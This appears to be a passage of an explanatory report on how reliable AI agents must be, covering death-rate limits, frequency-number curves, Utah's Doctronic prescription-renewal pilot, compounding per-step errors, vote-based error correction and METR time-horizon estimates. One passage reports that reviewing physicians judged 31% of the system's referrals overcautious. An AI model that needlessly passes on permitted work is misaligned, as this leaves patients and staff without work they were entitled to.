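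Like the hardware targets for cars, a limit per hour doesn't cap the total number of deaths. Suppose each automated vehicle runs for 3,000 hours a year. At the indicative rate, 1,500 vehicles would kill about one person every two years, and a million vehicles would kill 300 people a year. The EU indirectly limited the total by allowing only 1,500 registrations a year of each type of fully automated vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that restriction, first for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, but did not change the indicative rate. To keep deaths from a million vehicles to ten a year, a regulator would have to set the limit at about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

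A death rate also treats a hundred crashes that kill one person each like one accident that kills a hundred. Regulators of chemical plants and dams often want to treat them differently, and use frequency-number curves to do so. The curve shows how often accidents may kill at least N people:

F = k / Nᵃ

Here F is the highest tolerable frequency, k is the frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person, and a is the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic. The slope determines how much rarer large accidents must be. If k is one accident in 1,000 years, the limits are:

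| People killed | Slope of 1 | Slope of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| At least 10 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| At least 100 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| At least 1,000 | Once in a million years | Once in a billion years |

With a slope of 1, accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000 people may cause as many deaths in the long run as accidents that kill between 10 and 100. With a slope of 2, they may cause only a tenth as many. The Netherlands has used a slope of 2 for hazardous plants, and the last column gives its limits for 10 and 100 deaths. The argument for the steeper slope is that a disaster does damage beyond the individual deaths, for instance by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a town. The objection is that society then pays more to save a person from a large accident than from a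 small one, so the same money may save fewer people.

The choice of slope matters for AI because many copies of a system can share a fault. If an ordinary fault in a delivery vehicle could kill one person and a bad software update to the whole fleet could kill a hundred, the bad update must be a hundred times rarer than the ordinary fault with a slope of 1, and ten thousand times rarer with a slope of 2.

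Someone also has to decide whether the curve applies to each company separately or to everyone using the same model combined. If a thousand companies use a model and each gets its own allowance, the rule allows a thousand times as many accidents as it would if they shared a single limit. No regulator has settled either question for language-model agents.

### Setting a threshold for one use

Medical regulators sometimes accept error rates much higher than an aircraft engineer would. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. The minimums in its trial were 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly clears). It achieved about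 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease. A system that just met the minimums would miss 15 of them and send about 158 healthy people to a specialist unnecessarily, so 17% of its results would be wrong. But the healthy people would lose only an afternoon. The disease usually progresses slowly, and patients with a negative result are supposed to take the test again in a year. About half of Americans with diabetes skip the yearly eye examination. Specialists who found every case but saw only half of the patients would find 50 of the 100, while a test that everyone took at the family doctor's office would find 85.

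Utah is trying something similar with prescriptions, but without a pass mark. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. State and federal law don't technically allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the federal regulator signalled it would not intervene.

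The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), runs for 12 months. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. (Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) instead reported a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be a much longer trial.) The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no minimum rate of agreement.

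Doctronic's proposal cites a study in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but the study covered 500 urgent-care consultations, so it is weak evidence about renewals. The pilot's own figures are more useful. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals to physicians overcautious. A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of all recommended renewals. At these rates, the system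 would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 of those would get neither physician's approval.

The 97% is probably too high. The second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the score. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also relied on information the AI had gathered, so they might have missed a side effect that it failed to ask about. According to a State of Utah presentation, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which provides a human baseline, and an outside evaluation has begun.

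After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. The state's medical licensing board still asked in April for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that a renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient. Seven months in, physicians were still approving every renewal. In October Utah added three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that these could eventually run without human review.

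An error rate of a few percent can be tolerable for prescription renewals because most errors do little harm and somebody has time to correct them. Mello notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. A pharmacist may question a bad renewal, or the patient's doctor may spot it at the next visit. If one wrong renewal in 10,000 were fatal, a 3% error rate would cause three deaths per million renewals. Nobody can step in like this once an airliner's controls have failed, and a single failure can kill hundreds of people.

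But the one in 10,000 is invented, and the real figure must vary greatly between drugs. Doctronic's list includes vitamin D, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a mistake with either of those can cause a fatal bleed or a stroke. A single agreement rate for all 191 drugs could hide a dangerously low rate for a few of them. A separate threshold for each group of drugs would be safer.

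### Working back from the cost of checking

A company can also ask at what error rate a human check stops being worth its price. If R is the cost of the check and C is the average cost of an error that it would prevent, the break-even error rate is

p = R / C

Patients pay $4 for an AI renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a physician, which is $35 more. If the physician would catch every error and the average error costs $1,000, the AI costs less overall as long as it errs in less than 3.5% of cases. If the average error costs $10,000, the limit is 0.35%.

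This formula also helps in judging the three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999% accuracy) that Rabanser and colleagues expect high-stakes autonomy to need. They offer this range as a judgement, in reply to the suggestion that 99% might be good enough, and don't derive it from accident costs or from experience with deployed systems. Their experiments measured how consistently and predictably agents behave, which can't show how much accuracy a given job requires.

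The break-even formula gives a target of 99.9% when an error costs 1,000 times as much as a check, and 99.999% when it costs 100,000 times as much. If a check costs $35, those errors cost $35,000 and $3.5 million. That range is reasonable for work in which mistakes lead to lawsuits or serious injuries, so the claim is plausible as a rule of thumb. However, these targets are far too strict for an eye test that patients repeat every year, and too lax for a system that could kill hundreds of people at once.

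An advantage of the cost method is that a company can estimate both inputs from its own records. But it requires putting a price on injuries and deaths, which many people find objectionable, although any target above zero implies such a price. A more practical weakness is that the company saves the cost of the check while the customer or patient may suffer the error, so the calculation is fair only if C includes harm to everyone.

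The break-even rate also doesn't limit total losses. For the retailer with the refund agent, a $1 check saves $45 on average when a refund is wrong, so checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 2.2%. That is about 110 times the 0.02% rate that would keep losses at $200 a month. At the agent's actual error rate of 1%, checking would cost more than it saves, even though losses would exceed $200 a month without it.

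## Working out how reliable each step of a long task must be

A target such as one wrong refund in 5,000 applies to a whole task, but an agent works in steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. The more steps a task has, the more reliable each one must be.

Suppose a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and the task succeeds only if every step does. If the steps fail independently of each other, the probabilities multiply:

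success = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right sounds dependable, but it fails nearly two out of three 100-step tasks. To find the reliability a task demands, turn the formula around. If S is the success rate the task needs, then

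p = S^(1/n)

For a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, the success rate of each step, p, must be 0.9^(1/1000), or 99.9895%. This allows about one error in 10,000 steps. When the target is high, dividing the tolerable failure rate by the number of steps gives nearly the same answer (here 10% / 1,000 = 0.01%). A task ten times as long therefore needs one more nine of reliability per step to keep the same overall success rate. If the refund agent takes ten steps to settle a complaint and may get one refund in 5,000 wrong, it can make at most about one error in 50,000 steps.

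The formula applies only to steps that depend on each other. If an agent issues 1,000 separate refunds and gets 1% wrong, about 990 customers get the right amount. If the same agent performs a 1,000-step calculation in which each step uses the result of the previous one, it will almost never get the right answer.

### What it is worth to find and repair errors

So far, any error has been fatal. But suppose the agent, or something checking it, repairs a share r of errors before they do damage. If e is the error rate per step, the rate of errors that survive is

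effective error rate = e × (1 − r)

An agent that errs on 1% of steps but has 99% of its errors repaired has an effective error rate of 0.01% per step, so it would complete a 1,000-step task about 90% of the time (0.9999^1000). Good error-finding can therefore raise effective per-step reliability from 99% to 99.99%, the same as an agent that errs once in 10,000 steps and repairs nothing. If only 50% of errors were repaired, the effective error rate would be 0.5%, and the agent would complete the task less than 1% of the time.

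Agents seem to repair far fewer than 99% of their mistakes on their own. *ReflectPO* (2026), which trains models to recover from mistakes, measured how well the small model Qwen3-8B recovers without that training. On two benchmarks of simulated multi-turn tasks, 79% and 96% of its runs contained at least one error. The model later repaired about 19% of its wrong steps, which would reduce a 1% error rate only to 0.81%. These figures are approximate because another AI model decided which steps were wrong.

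Larger models make fewer errors, but they don't necessarily repair a larger share of them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models that tried to correct their own answers without outside help. The weakest, GPT-3.5, was right 66% of the time and repaired 27% of its errors. The strongest was right 94% of the time and repaired 17%. The proposed explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper. This is a reason to measure r, the share of errors repaired, separately instead of assuming that it rises with accuracy. It isn't a reason to prefer a weak model, because the strongest still ended up with far fewer errors (5% against 25%, if neither model changed any correct answers to wrong ones).

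Using a second model as the checker doesn't fully solve the problem. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models find mistakes in agents' work. The models' accuracy at locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs. So r tends to be lowest on long tasks, where a high r is most important.

Ordinary code is often a better checker than a language model. A developer writing for O'Reilly Radar had one model play blackjack according to written strategies and a second model check whether it had followed them. The checker was wrong 73% of the time. Replacing it with a lookup table raised the share of hands that passed from 48% to 79%, the biggest gain from any change the developer made. All of that gain came from no longer rejecting hands the first model had played correctly. The formula for r leaves out such false alarms, which can waste a lot of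 correct work.

Repairing an error also requires a way to return to the state before it. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved the state of both the agent and its environment at checkpoints, so the agent could return to an earlier point and try again with what it had learned. This raised success rates across several models. But restoring a checkpoint can't undo a sent email or a payment, so errors in those steps count as repaired only if someone finds them before the email or payment is sent.

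### Why small gains per step matter, and how errors breed errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around in another way, to find how many steps a model can complete at a given success rate:

n = ln S / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of finishing about 69 steps. At 99.5%, this rises to about 138 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. The last model can do tasks ten times as long as the first, but it would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps. Progress can therefore seem to slow on short tests while the length of tasks that models can finish grows quickly.

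Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they carry out good plans badly. They therefore designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. In each turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total.

The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test answered without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy would have taken more than four times as many turns to fail that often. The models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly when they did only one of these, so the difficulty was mostly in keeping the total up to date.

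Accuracy also fell as the task went on, and the researchers tested whether the models' own mistakes contributed. They rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record had no errors, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, presumably because the text had become long. It fell further as they inserted more errors. Very large models handled the long text well, but inserted errors still made them less accurate. This is probably because language models learn to continue text in the way it has been going, so a record full of mistakes makes them more likely to produce further mistakes.

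This effect matters in tasks where people hope to tolerate or repair errors. One mistake makes an agent more likely to make another, so the effective error rate is higher than e × (1 − r) unless someone also removes the mistake from the record. The effect doesn't matter in a task where any error is fatal, because the task fails at the first mistake.

Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of the earlier answers in the record were wrong. Reasoning also let models complete more steps in one reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the pⁿ formula, these results correspond to about one error in 9,800 steps, one in 1,900 and one in 540. All three models are now old and the task is very simple, so these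 figures are a poor guide to what agents achieve in real work.

Newer experiments confirm that p depends heavily on the set-up. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls that each depended on the previous ones. If it had got each step right 99% of the time, it would have succeeded in 14% of runs. On one provider's servers, it got 21 of 34 completed runs right, or 62%, which corresponds to one error in about 400 steps. However, another 71 runs there never produced an answer. Some were trial runs that the researchers aborted, but if all 71 count as failures, the success rate falls to 20%.

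Success depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context, the text it works from. Sinha and colleagues found nearly the opposite for a model without reasoning, which did better when it could see only the last few turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserting blocks of other text made models much worse at keeping a written counter but harmed their work on individual items far less. A company should therefore measure p with the same model, history and tools that it will use in service.

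### A million steps without an error

A long chain can be made reliable without a better model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got one move in 1,000 wrong would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of finishing.

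The researchers made every move a separate task. For each one, they made a fresh call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model without a reasoning mode, and gave it the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. This kept the text short and prevented earlier confusion from affecting later moves.

The system then asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

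1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

When errors are rare, the chance of accepting a wrong move is roughly the error rate to the power k, where k is the lead in votes a move needs to be accepted. With a lead of three, an error rate of one in 1,000 becomes one in a billion, so a million moves would all be right about 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and their system made every move correctly.

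Voting took at least three calls per move, or more than three million in all. The number of calls grows only slightly faster than the length of the task, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a 1% error rate and a target success rate of 90%, for example, a million steps need a lead of four votes and a billion steps need five.

Splitting the task into single moves was essential. If each call made 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy per move, nearly every answer would contain a mistake, and the voting would cost about 23,000 times as much according to the paper's formula.

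Voting helps only if the calls don't keep producing the same mistake. The researchers noticed that very long or badly formatted answers were often wrong, and that these errors tended to recur on the same move. They therefore discarded such answers instead of trying to fix them. Even so, one move took 18 votes for no obvious reason.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The steps are known in advance, each call needs only a short description of the current position, and correct answers to the same step are identical, so a program can count votes. (A short program could also solve the whole puzzle without AI, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge.) In most office work, good answers will be worded differently, as with two replies to the same complaint. Counting votes then requires judging whether they amount to the same answer, and that judgment can be wrong too. Agents also often can't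 know the next step until they see the result of the last one.

Voting can fail even when the strategy is known and the answers can be compared. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried single-step voting with newer models, including GPT-5.2, on Checkers Jumping, another puzzle, in which two rows of pieces swap places. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move of the versions they tested. In Checkers Jumping, the models got most moves right nearly every time, but on larger boards they got a few specific moves wrong more than half the time. On those moves, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

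Suppose a model solving a 195-move puzzle is always right on 194 moves and right 40% of the time on the other. Its average accuracy is 99.7%. If the errors were spread evenly across the moves, voting on each move until one answer led by three would make failure extremely unlikely. With all the errors on one move, the model succeeds 40% of the time without voting, 23% with a lead of three and less than 2% with a lead of ten. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, so anyone planning to rely on votes should test each kind of step separately.

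Pushkin and Abbé solved some of the hard moves by giving the model a little more context. When the votes disagreed, the system had the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current and previous positions, then combined the predictions. This let o4-mini solve puzzles of 195 moves, while single-step methods failed beyond 143. Completely isolating each step protects it from earlier mistakes, but makes it impossible to detect that a move isn't leading to a solution.

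### When accuracy collapses instead of declining

Under the pⁿ formula, success falls gradually as a task gets longer, but for some skills a developer can't measure a short task and use the formula to calculate success on longer ones. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical letters in a row, without tools. Every model whose limit they could determine lost count at some length. The median limit was 50 letters and the highest was 627.

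The models counted almost perfectly up to their limit and then failed abruptly. Typically, accuracy dropped from above 80% to below 20% over a range one-tenth as long as the limit, or about five letters for the median model. If each letter carried a constant risk of error, a model with 50% accuracy at 50 letters would drop from 80% to 20% between 16 and 116 letters. Because the actual drop is so sudden, a test with 30 letters would not show how a model performs at 60.

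Letting the models reason first didn't raise the median counting limit, although they produced 224 times as much output. Dai and Fan suggest that reasoning helps when a model can write down an intermediate result and find the place it belongs to, which it can't do when the letters are all identical. The models they tested on tasks with a running value that can be written down got much further, sometimes several times their counting limit.

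In the first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan concluded from 126 model variants that models only appear to follow rules and start guessing once they run out of internal states. The revised version is rightly more cautious, because many wrong answers turned out to be off by a fixed amount, such as exactly 100, which isn't guessing. Dai and Fan now call it a hypothesis that counting measures something long tasks need. Their best evidence is that models with higher counting limits also tend to complete longer software tasks, even after allowing for general ability, but this comparison covers only 24 models. An agent with a command line can count letters with code, so the result is more relevant to things an agent never writes down, such as how many of a customer's conditions it has already met.

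### Which real tasks fit the formula

The pⁿ formula fits tasks in which each step uses the previous result, nothing checks the intermediate results, and the final answer is either right or useless. Examples are calculating a tax bill in which each line depends on the one before, and copying an account number through a series of systems. The formula also fits sequences of irreversible actions, such as deleting files or sending payments, if a single mistake is unacceptable.

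Most of what agents do is more forgiving. An agent fixing a software bug may open the wrong file, find nothing and move on. If it writes faulty code, the program may not run, or a test may fail and show it where to look. To allow for this, multiply the error rate by the share of errors that would matter if nobody repaired them, h:

effective error rate = e × h × (1 − r)

Suppose such an agent errs on 2% of its steps, half of those errors are harmless, and tests lead it to repair 90% of the rest. Its effective error rate is then 0.1% per step, so a 100-step job succeeds 90% of the time, whereas the simple formula predicts 13%. These figures are invented, but they show how an agent can do useful work with an error rate that would be hopeless in a long calculation. Success also depends heavily on the tests, and would fall to 61% if they missed half of the harmful errors instead of a tenth.

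Many tasks combine both kinds of step. The refund agent can look up an order again if it opens the wrong one, but it can't easily take back a payment. Adding a single check just before the payment, to catch mistakes from all the earlier steps, is usually easier than making every step extremely reliable. The agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and the limit is 0.02%, so the check would have to stop 98% of the wrong refunds, compared with the 90% that the clerk caught in the original arrangement.

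## Estimating reliability from success rates on tasks of different length

Companies rarely know an agent's error rate per step, or even how many steps a job will take. Researchers have more often measured how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Such data can give an estimate of how short a task must be for an agent to succeed 99% of the time, but the estimate depends heavily on which curve one fits to the data.

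### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's method, and METR has since expanded the set of tasks to 228. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they take a person anywhere from seconds to more than 20 hours.

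According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An agent then tries each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

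Here t is the time a person needs, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A 12-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so an employee who knows the project might need much less than 12 hours for a task rated at that length.

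### The latest values and how far to trust them

A March note by METR (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. So a company that wants the agent to succeed four times in five, rather than half the time, has to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

Both values are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon and warns against taking the number literally. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of them and estimated the rest. A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are publicly available, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly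 because the model had done very well on a few public optimisation tasks.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

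When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. It has since built longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, more than three times Opus 4.6's horizon. Opus 4.6 is still the better example for calculations because its 50% and 80% horizons are both below the 16-hour limit.

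Time horizons also describe only the kind of work METR tests. METR (2026) reported in a January note that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when agents operated a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio held for Opus 4.6, its 12 hours would shrink to between 7 and 18 minutes, so the retailer shouldn't apply the software figure to a refund agent that clicks through web pages. Work that requires judgment is even harder to measure this way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

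### A constant chance of failure

Extrapolating from these readings to 99% requires a theory of how success falls with task length. The simplest is that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this theory fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. The theory uses the pⁿ formula, with n counting minutes of human work instead of steps. It implies that each agent has a half-life, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

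Under this model, the hazard rate is constant and one horizon determines all the others:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by ten.

Ord checked the formula against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model METR had tested, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. For Opus 4.6, it predicts 3 hours 51 minutes, more than three times the 70 minutes METR measured.

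### A chance of failure that falls with length

Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape k determines how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, with little change as models improved, and about 0.37 for people.

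The difference is easiest to see when the 50% horizon is the same. If it is one hour, the success rates are:

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A low k means higher success rates on long tasks but lower ones on short tasks. Anyone who needs high reliability has to look at short tasks, so Hamilton's result is bad news for them.

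In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within each task. For example, suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one, and gets equal numbers of both. In the first hour it fails on 25.5% of all tasks. Half of the hard tasks have then failed, so most of the remaining tasks are easy, and the failure rate among those remaining falls to 17% in the second hour and 11% in the third. No task has become any safer,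 so the falling rate doesn't show that an agent needs less watching after it has worked well for an hour. The same effect could explain some of the gap between people and agents, because the human data combine people of different abilities.

### Three estimates of a 99% horizon

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon for any model, but one can extrapolate one for Opus 4.6 from its published readings. The constant-hazard curve needs only the 50% reading of 719 minutes. The other two curves have a second parameter, so they can also pass through the 80% reading of 70 minutes. For the Weibull curve this requires

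k = ln(ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) / ln(70/719) = 0.487

and for METR's curve, which statisticians call log-logistic,

β = ln(1/4) / ln(70/719) = 0.595

The three curves then give these horizons:

| Curve | Horizon at success rate p | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 719 min × ln(p) / ln(0.5) | 1 h 49 min | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Weibull | 719 min × (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/0.487) | 15 minutes | 7 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
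| Log-logistic | 719 min × (1/p − 1)^(1/0.595) | 18 minutes | 19 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The 99% horizon is between seven seconds and ten minutes, depending on the curve. If a company gives the agent ten-minute tasks, constant hazard predicts that it will fail about one in 100. The Weibull curve predicts one in 12 and the log-logistic curve one in 14. The Weibull and log-logistic curves are more credible because constant hazard fits the 80% reading so poorly.

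None of these figures should go into a safety case, though. Nobody does useful work in six hundredths of a second, which suggests that the curves stop meaning much well before 99.9%. The Weibull and log-logistic results also look closer together than they should, because both curves were made to pass through the same two points. Ord reports that when Hamilton fitted each curve to the full data instead, the Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth of the log-logistic's. The log-logistic fitted slightly better, but not by enough to settle which curve is right, and Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori.

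Small changes in the measured horizons affect the 99% estimate almost as much as the choice of curve. METR tried to correct for noise in the human times, which tends to make the best models' 50% horizons too long and their 80% horizons too short. The correction cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 76 minutes. With these values, the same formulas give a 99% horizon of 34 seconds for the Weibull curve and 71 seconds for the log-logistic, four or five times as long as before. METR warns against relying on the corrected values, which are very uncertain. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons, one of the two points that fix these curves, are off by an order of magnitude.

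Minutes are also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it does over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A company therefore can't count on an agent being much more reliable at four-minute tasks than at fifteen-minute ones. Any curve that falls smoothly from 12 hours to a few seconds also passes through this range of nearly constant difficulty.

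### Failures on very easy tasks

Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them. METR's curve puts the failure rate on very short tasks close to zero, so even a few such failures make the whole curve shallower. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a pass. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

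These failures matter a great deal to anyone who needs 99% reliability. Giving an agent shorter tasks reduces the failures caused by length, but the agent may still misread a simple instruction or format an answer wrongly on a task of any length. One of METR's alternative models allows for this by capping success at 99.5%, roughly in line with research on how often people fail at trivial tasks. METR chose the cap without much study, but with any cap, an agent has no horizon for success rates above it. If the cap is 99.5%, no task is short enough for the agent to succeed 99.9% of the time.

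### Whether the 99% horizon follows the same trend

METR gives practical reasons for not measuring the 99% horizon. Measuring it would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. Broken tasks would also distort the result. If one task in 100 had a faulty scoring program that rejected every answer, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

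METR nevertheless expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days respectively in the original data. But Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" and says that much useful work requires that level of reliability.

The two views are compatible, because METR is talking about growth and Ord about the present level. Hamilton's results support METR. If k stays at about 0.6 and only λ increases, every horizon grows by the same factor, so when a model's 50% horizon doubles, its 99% horizon doubles too. But someone deciding what to delegate today needs to know the present level, not just the growth rate. A twentyfold disagreement about that level equals more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

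METR's expectation could be wrong because it rests on the 50% and 80% success rates, which are both far below 99%. At those rates, failures on hard tasks outnumber careless failures on easy ones. If developers make models more capable but not more careful, the 50% and 80% horizons will keep growing while the 99% horizon falls behind.

### Why "80% reliable" is not an 80% chance on your task

Even a perfectly measured horizon is an average over many tasks. METR then estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

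In the data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, the agent either passed every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If an agent's chance of success depended only on task length, and each run were independent, the share would have been about 60%.

An agent with an 80% time horizon of 70 minutes might succeed every time on eight out of ten 70-minute tasks and fail every time on the other two. The 80% figure is irrelevant to a company whose work resembles those two, and running the agent again won't help.

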